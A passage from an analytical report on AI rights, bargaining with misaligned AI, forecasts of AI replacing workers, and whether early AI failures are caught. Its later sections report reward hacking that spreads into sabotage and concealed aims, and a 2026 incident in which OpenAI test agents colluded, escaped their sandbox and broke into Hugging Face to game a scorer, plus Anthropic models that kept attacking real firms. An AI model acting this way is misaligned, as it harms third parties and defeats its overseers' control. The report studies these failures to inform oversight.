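Gains from trade may fail to keep the peace, even while they last, if everyone expects them to end. With *g* at 2 and *d* at 0.95, ten more years of trade are worth about 16. One side might want to collect those gains and then attack, but its opponent could also expect trade to end and would rather strike first. Salib accepted this in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety podcast, saying that both sides need to believe trade could keep benefiting them indefinitely (Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*). Asked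 how much people should worry that trade would help AI systems prepare for war, he answered "medium worried".

He also told Filan that the United States could take Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, but that buying Guatemalan coffee is cheaper. This shows that a strong country may prefer to trade with a weak one. The example would be less reassuring if the United States had robots that could grow the coffee and wanted the land.

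### Who would enforce the contracts

The model depends on courts that are independent of both sides. If AI systems did most of the work of government, they would also decide the cases and enforce the judgments. If a woman leased her warehouse to a company run by an AI system and the company stopped paying, one AI system could hear her claim, another could hear the appeal, and a third could control the bailiffs. If these systems had the same aims as the tenant, she might never get her money.

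Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that neither side of a general peace treaty could credibly promise not to capture the courts. They expect small contracts to avoid this problem because breaking one would leave the courts intact. But if AI systems lawfully ran the courts, even a small contract like the warehouse lease would have the same problem.

One reply is that AI systems would need protection from one another. A shipping company and a port, both run by AI, might disagree about who should pay for a damaged crane. Each would want a court that applied the same rules every time. If judges began to ignore contracts with people, other AI systems might reasonably wonder whether their own contracts were safe.

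This reply gives AI systems a reason to maintain courts, but those courts might still not protect people. A legal system can be reliable for most of its users while it robs one group. Elsewhere in their argument, Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they owned and used the proceeds to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese trader, because they couldn't recover a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. This damaged trade for everyone, as the reply predicts, but the Inquisition continued because it benefited from the seizures and even the king could do little to stop it.

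People's property would be safer if AI systems could not take it without endangering their own. Suppose people and AI systems hold the same kind of shares in a power company. A court that cancelled the human shares would give the AI shareholders reason to worry about theirs. Cancelling a pension paid only to people would pose much less risk to anyone else.

Political power might matter less if people had something to trade. Salib and Goldstein note that governments rarely tax away everything that foreign companies and immigrants own, even though these groups often can't vote, because the country benefits from doing business with them. They suggest that AI systems might be secure without a vote for the same reason. If AI systems ran the state, people could be in the foreigners' position, but their property would be safe only while the systems had something to gain from trading with them.

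### How little a settlement could leave people

Even a lasting peace could be a bad deal for people, because each side's share depends partly on what it could get by fighting. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that would destroy 20% of all resources. Fighting would therefore get each side 40% of the resources on average, so each would accept any settlement that gave it more.

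If the AI side instead has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 72% from the war, and people can expect 8%. Both sides would prefer any settlement that gave people between 8% and 28% to war. People would avoid a war they would probably lose, but they would go from owning nearly everything to owning 28% at most.

*Agenda*, a proposal for ways to bargain with misaligned AI systems, applies this to extreme cases. A system with a 20% chance of taking over might agree to leave people with 80% of what there was to divide. One with a 99.9% chance might offer them 0.1% of the reachable universe. *Agenda* describes the second offer as better than war, but also as a sign that people had already failed catastrophically at alignment. It adds that better security would let people give up less in a deal, since the first system would have to settle for a smaller share if it learned of a defence that cut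 its chances to 5%.

A critic of Barnett accepts that negotiation might be best for everyone once a misaligned system has the power to destroy humanity, but argues that most people could still end up worse off than they are now. People could not bargain for more resources than the system would use in killing them, and poisoning the water or spreading a disease might use very few. But people need a lot to live on. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take roughly 5% of the world's land, and farming already uses about a third of it. An AI system trying to expand quickly might have the most use for those resources in its early years, when any delay would slow all its later growth.

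People could threaten to destroy things the system wanted, but the critic doubts that even every nuclear weapon would do enough damage. Barnett himself puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, if AI transforms the world this century. The critic thinks this risk is too high to justify hurrying towards such a bargain. The 5% land figure is only a rough guide, since a richer economy might produce food and housing much more efficiently, though that would take time.

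Reaching any agreement would also be difficult. *Agenda* asks how a system could reveal that it was misaligned without giving its developers a reason to delete it. It suggests that each side could send a trusted AI delegate to negotiate in a sealed computer environment and then erase the delegates' memories. But no company or government can make a promise on behalf of all humanity. A fair agreement could also break down if the system became more powerful. If it had an even chance of winning a conflict when the agreement was made, and that chance later rose to 90%, it might demand new terms.

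### Limits on the rights

Salib and Goldstein don't expect legal rights to restrain a system that could defeat people with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. If the first candidates for rights are that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." They think a system would have to be extremely powerful to be in that position, because people could destroy things it wanted even while they were losing.

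Rights could also make matters worse. A moderately powerful system might keep the peace for years, use its earnings to become much stronger, and then attack when people no longer had a chance of winning. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. They might have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves freely.

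Fines could enforce these duties, because a system with money would have something to lose. An ordinary fine, based on the harm done, would be too small because a forbidden upgrade might hurt nobody at first. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how far the upgrade moved the system towards becoming impossible to control. They also suggest ways for people to make an attack less worthwhile. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would an emergency system for halting production of advanced chips.

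These safeguards would be easiest to use before AI systems had broadly replaced human workers, while people still worked as the inspectors and officials who enforced them. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to take away AI systems' rights if the systems did something frightening, but a country that already depended on them might be unable to do so.

### Whether a future shaped by other minds would be worse

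Some people question whether losing control to AI would be bad at all. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has defended the idea that AI could succeed humanity, and Paul Christiano has written about when an AI system that doesn't share human values would still have moral value. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett bases one argument for taking such systems' goals seriously on preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is how far everyone gets what they want. Barnett argues that if an AI system's mind is as sophisticated as a person's, it seems arbitrary to put human preferences first.

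The main objection is that a system could have goals without experiences. It might spend a billion years discovering prime numbers and never enjoy finding one. Philosophers disagree about whether a being must be conscious, or able to feel pleasure and pain, for its interests to matter. Salib and Goldstein note that scientists also have several competing theories of how consciousness arises. If machines without experiences replaced people, the future could be full of activity that benefits nobody.

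Conscious AI systems might not create a good future either. *Agenda* predicts that most systems built with today's methods would not reliably care about the welfare of other AI systems, let alone people. If some AI systems have interests that matter, people have a reason to share resources with them, but that doesn't entitle the systems to take everything from people, whose interests matter too.

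## How quickly AI could replace workers and officials

Bad goals are easier to correct and contracts are easier to enforce while people still do most of the work, so it matters how soon AI systems could take it over. That depends on what the systems can do, but also on how soon firms adopt them and governments give them authority. As of late 2026, there is much more evidence about the systems' abilities than about adoption or authority.

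### The length of task that AI systems can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and times their work. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the system usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

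*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the best models' horizon at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more long tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because few of its tasks were long enough to test such a model.

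*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

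A working year is about 2,000 hours. A 16-hour horizon would have to grow 125-fold to reach that, which takes about seven doublings (log₂ 125 = 6.97). A 40-hour horizon would have to grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings.

| Time for the horizon to double | From 16 hours, in May 2026 | From 40 hours, in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | 17 months |
| 3.6 months | 25 months | 20 months |
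| 4 months | 28 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 49 months | 40 months |

All these dates fall between early 2028 and mid-2030, and they depend more on how fast the time horizons double than on the starting horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by three to nine months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

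The success rate also matters. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is only about 4 hours at an 80% success rate, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Starting from 4 hours adds two doublings, or between 6 and 14 months. A curve through those two points would be roughly

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/16)

where t is the number of hours a person would need. By this formula the model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks. An employer who needed 99% reliability could give it only tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks could distort them, so the last figure is only a rough guide.

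These percentages are averages, and a system fails more often on some tasks than on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could safely hand those over.

A year-long horizon would not mean that AI could do every job. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR compares the people it times to new hires, who know little about the project, so an experienced employee might do far more in the same time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also looked at areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential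 growth from very different levels. The extrapolation leaves out most physical work and does not measure whether a hospital would trust the system with a patient.

It could also make some jobs look safer than they are. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however long they take in total. A passport officer who decides one application an hour never does a year-long task, so a system might be able to replace her well before its horizon reached a year.

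Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks and has risen more steadily. Epoch puts its growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two figures imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's latest estimate. This agreement only modestly supports that estimate, because the rule comes from models that METR tested.

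### Whether AI can complete paid work

Judgment is harder to test than code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that clients paid for. It includes 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, such as floor plans, advertisements, data analysis and 3D models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the median project as 11.5 hours of work for $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as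 good as the freelancer's.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test on which the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that about eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The top score rose about sixfold, and another rise of that size would take it to about 100%. Two scores are too few to tell whether the remaining projects are much harder than those agents can already do.

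Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. A model may take minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours, but models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly. The extrapolation to a working year assumes that longer tasks are harder, so it has little bearing on this kind of work. Even a perfect score would not show that agents could replace workers broadly, since the researchers left out physical work, projects that involve talking to clients, and projects whose results take a long time to judge.

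Firms might also overestimate what AI can do if they let AI check its own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human judges on earlier AI models. The automated judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges accepted. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from its crude 3D model. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right program.

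Models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by an experienced human, without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human in about 71% of comparisons. The same model scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks are well-defined office assignments, while the Index's freelance projects often require several kinds of file that must be consistent with one another, so a model can evidently do parts of a job well long before it can complete a whole project.

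A more advanced model doesn't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's own version of GDPval. The scale works like a chess rating, so a 45-point gap means judges would prefer the earlier model's work about 56% of the time. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which gained 6.2 percentage points on the company's internal GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

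Epoch tested six AI models, including the two ranked highest on its own index, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch is one small research organization and may not represent the whole economy, but its work is mostly reading, analysis and writing on a computer, which these systems should be good at.

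### Use and output

Statistics on adoption show much slower change. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Census Bureau's regular survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take more than eleven years to reach 90%. Adoption often speeds up partway through, so this is not a forecast. But the survey counts a firm as a user even if it has replaced nobody, so the figures overstate how far AI has replaced workers.

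Larger companies are moving faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Simple arithmetic can produce such a gap. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes

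0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

of the original time, so a team can release 30% more programs. Even if the code took no time at all, the team could release only 56% more, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and get approval to release it. Finding anyone who wants the program is yet another problem, and faster coding doesn't solve it.

Work may also change instead of disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI sells the technology, so it has an interest in the result, and data from one platform can't show what happened to freelancers who left it.

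Heavy use of AI can be expensive as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less to use its own models. AI can replace workers broadly only if it costs no more than they do, and few employers could afford $600,000 a year for the work of an ordinary clerk.

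### Whether AI could shorten the delay itself

Unlike earlier technologies, AI might reorganize work around itself. AI companies are the best place to look for evidence of this, because they have the newest systems, staff who understand them and strong reasons to use them.

In October, agents at OpenAI completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. They had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people remain central to the research. The Russian report says most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people, though one researcher credited an agent with important ideas.

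Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same kind of data. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure allows for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap, perhaps as much as a factor of ten, could be because people at these companies know their own projects well and work faster than the people METR times, who are new to the projects.

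Progress on real tasks has still been quick. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate had roughly doubled or more in seven months. At METR's latest pace, it would have nearly quadrupled. The comparison is loose because researchers may have assigned different kinds of tasks as the agents improved.

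In a separate investigation, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up AI research as a whole. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant rather than leaving it to work alone. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those guesses very little weight.

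Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR is also confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks.

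Even if METR is right, progress may not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before. He is less sure that automated research would then speed itself up, because researchers need computers to run experiments, and adding researchers helps little when all the computers are in use. A doubling without such a bottleneck rules out the view that the bottleneck would appear immediately, but it could still appear later.

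An AI company also has unusually few obstacles to adopting AI. It owns the code and the computers, and it can test a change overnight and undo it the next morning. A hospital can't reorganize its wards that way. AI could speed up the planning and programming involved in adoption, but it would do less to change patients' desire to see a human doctor or laws that require a licensed engineer to approve a bridge.

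### What governments have handed over

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system that had been a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. The title is little evidence of who makes the decisions, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, and Rama said that decisions on contracts would pass to it step by step.

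Some computer systems without an official title have more power than some that have one. Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to assess income tax entirely by computer unless the case needs an official's attention. Many taxpayers would receive a bill, and the computer's assessment would stand unless they objected.

Governments can automate officials' work with basic software. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that benefit claimants had reported with their tax records. Its central calculation was simple division. It often spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year, so a student who worked only in the summer could appear to have earned money while claiming benefits. The student then had to prove she didn't owe a debt. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

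A person's signature on a decision doesn't prove that the person made it. An official who has to approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated people's credit scores and left banks to decide on loans. It held that producing a score could itself count as an automated decision if the bank relied on the score heavily.

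The same question is more serious in war. US military policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but people can disagree about what is appropriate. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target in Gaza by a system called Lavender. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently. If Abraham's sources were right, the system made most of the choices, although officers still had formal authority over them.

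An agency can test how much authority its officials have in practice. If they rarely overrule an AI system's recommendations, that could mean the system is excellent or that nobody reads them. The agency could find out which by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and seeing whether officials catch them. Officials' authority also depends on whether those who disagree have time to investigate, access to the evidence and no reason to fear for their jobs.

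All these cases are much narrower than AI systems running a government, and ministers, courts and parliaments can still take the powers back, as Australia did. The cases also suggest that the need for new laws might delay the broad replacement of people by AI less than one would expect. A ministry that already issues decisions made by computer could replace a simple formula with a far more capable model, and perhaps give it harder cases, without asking parliament.

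### What forecasters expect

The most alarmed forecasters expect a transformation very soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Paul Christiano, whose test for a sudden jump in economic growth Garfinkel cites, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Both statements appear in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which describes such short timelines as outliers. Even among people who worry most about AI, the usual view is that the extreme risks are a few years away.

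The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a very different answer in spring 2026, with a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. The median for forecasters with exceptional records was 2047. The definition required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It did not cover robots or whether anyone would put the systems in charge.

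These forecasts are about different events, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 overstates the disagreement. The same person could, without contradiction, expect AI to transform AI research in 2028 and most plumbers, nurses and judges to still be working in 2040.

Some forecasts of AI progress now look too low and others too high. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold yearly growth. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam, however, calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by more than a hundredfold. Forecasters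 who study benchmarks have tended to underestimate progress on them, while those who expected benchmark results to carry over directly to ordinary work have overestimated what AI can do there.

On this evidence, AI could within a few years take over much of the computer work whose results can be checked, including a large part of AI research. Sudden deployment across nearly all paid work and government looks considerably less likely, but rapid progress in AI research could change that before any effect appeared in employment statistics.

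Rapid replacement would look more likely if human judges accepted most of the AI's work on the Remote Labor Index, or if Epoch found a model that met its standard for an employee. If finished software, company profits and output per worker began to rise as quickly as benchmark scores, that would be a stronger sign, because it would mean the slow parts of the work had also sped up. Cheap robots that could work in unfamiliar homes and hospitals would remove another large obstacle. In government, the main sign would be agencies no longer employing people who could do the work themselves.

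## Whether early failures are noticed and corrected

Garfinkel's argument that people will correct bad goals depends on three predictions: AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, people will notice the small failures, and they will then fix the causes. AI developers disclosed enough failures in 2025 and 2026 to check all three predictions, although most of these failures happened in research and testing rather than in ordinary use.

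How to fix a failure depends on its cause. Suppose an AI bookkeeper forges a receipt. It might do so only to get a better score, because the software that scores its work rejects files without receipts. It might have good reason to think the accounts are a training exercise, in which case the people who set up the task are largely at fault. Or it might forge receipts whether or not anyone is scoring it, because doing so serves an aim it keeps from one job to the next. The last case would be the most worrying, but the three can overlap.

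### When cheating spreads

Developers improve AI systems partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a system's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Systems often learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The benefits office's system did this when it closed cases by rejecting them. Most cases of reward hacking are minor, so they would be a useful early warning if they stayed minor.

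*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat in training also starts to misbehave in other ways. The researchers took a model at an early stage of training and gave it invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers. When they asked it to work on software for catching reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

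Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks that involved software tools. A company that tested it only in conversation would have passed it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks worked much better. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being bad in general, and that permission to cheat broke the association.

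The researchers made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the experiment can't show how often it spreads in ordinary training. It does show people finding a serious fault in a model and largely removing it. However, *Conditional misalignment*, a paper from April 2026, warns that common fixes can hide this kind of misbehaviour so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. For example, a model might behave well in every ordinary test and misbehave only when a request resembles the tasks on which it learned to cheat. Its developers would see the test results improve and conclude that they had solved the problem.

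A survey from the same month, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes how the habit could grow. A system first exploits a weakness in one task, then learns a more general way to find out what scorers reward, and in some cases starts adapting its behaviour to whoever is evaluating it. An incident at OpenAI three months later fits much of this description.

### The Hugging Face incident

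In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its commercial products to measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

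Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

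The agents were interested in Hugging Face mainly because they hoped files there would reveal how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because the specified weakness could not do what the task required, and they wanted to make the program pass them anyway. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

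Figures from OpenAI also point to the impossible tasks. Its test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Tasks from that group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed.

The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had worked out the test's answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check their records to see how they had found them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

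The agents were mainly pursuing a score, and a badly set-up test made the problem worse. Those two facts don't explain why some agents ran experiments to get results that might help others, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they extended the habit to channels it had not approved. It also found that the research model had sometimes earned high scores in training by cheating or by using parts of the computer system that were off limits, and that both became more common as training went on. A system can carry habits like these from one task to the next, much as it would a lasting goal, even if no agent planned anything beyond the test.

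Most of the agents whose reasoning METR examined knew that the attack was outside their instructions. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. A few declined to take particular steps on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to do so.

Some of Karnofsky's critics doubted that copies of an AI system would cooperate against their owners' wishes. In this incident, hundreds of agents did so without being asked, although they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. Nearly all were copies of one model, so the incident provides little evidence about whether systems with different designs and aims would cooperate. The incident also weakens Garfinkel's 2020 observation that systems in unfamiliar situations mostly behaved foolishly. The agents were wrong about how the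 test worked, but they acted on their mistake skillfully enough to take control of part of another company's computers.

METR's inquiry had a version of the problem that Amodei describes, in which an auditor shares the flaws of the system it audits. The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. The model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

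### What people noticed before the breach

Small failures did come first. The table gives the main events, most of them from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another, then reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared service inside OpenAI | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
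| 4–7 July | Crashed the service with heavy traffic | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known hole and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |

An OpenAI team therefore saw part of the problem more than six weeks before the breach, and on-call staff had linked it to this test two weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that when staff investigated in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

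People acted quickly on 5 July, but they repaired the computers without changing the model. The research model had done some of its training while agents were using the first message board. After testing resumed, its agents found another way onto the internet in less than a day. A town might have the same trouble with an AI purchasing system that splits large orders to stay under a spending limit. The town could ban split orders, but a system that had learned to look for ways around limits would probably find another way.

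The agents were also easy to notice because there were so many of them. OpenAI opened its investigation on 5 July after their traffic crashed a service. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI learned, nine days after the first break-in, that its agents were responsible. A few quiet agents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Once the company looked, it found all the incidents within two days. It contacted the three affected organizations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected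 anything.

The set-up was much more to blame in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. Anthropic asked its models to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computers and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that provided the test. When they came across real companies, they mostly took them for part of the exercise.

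The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 realized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but this never caused it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. The model had recognized that this would be wrong on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer internal model broke into one company, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

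Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That description is reasonable for the newest model but fits Opus 4.7 less well, because when a model knows it is attacking a real company and continues, better network settings would contain the problem but not fix it. OpenAI judged its own incident more severely, concluding that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop.

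The newest of Anthropic's three models behaved best, as we would expect if developers were correcting the fault. But the models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

People discovered other failures by looking for them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Associated Press reported in September that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The number of incidents known at any date is therefore not a reliable count of those that had happened.

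### What the developers did next

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company also paused other training of its most advanced models while it moved resources to safety. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

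The company also now has other AI systems check more of the reasoning its agents write out as they work, looking for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company is judging its own system with hindsight.

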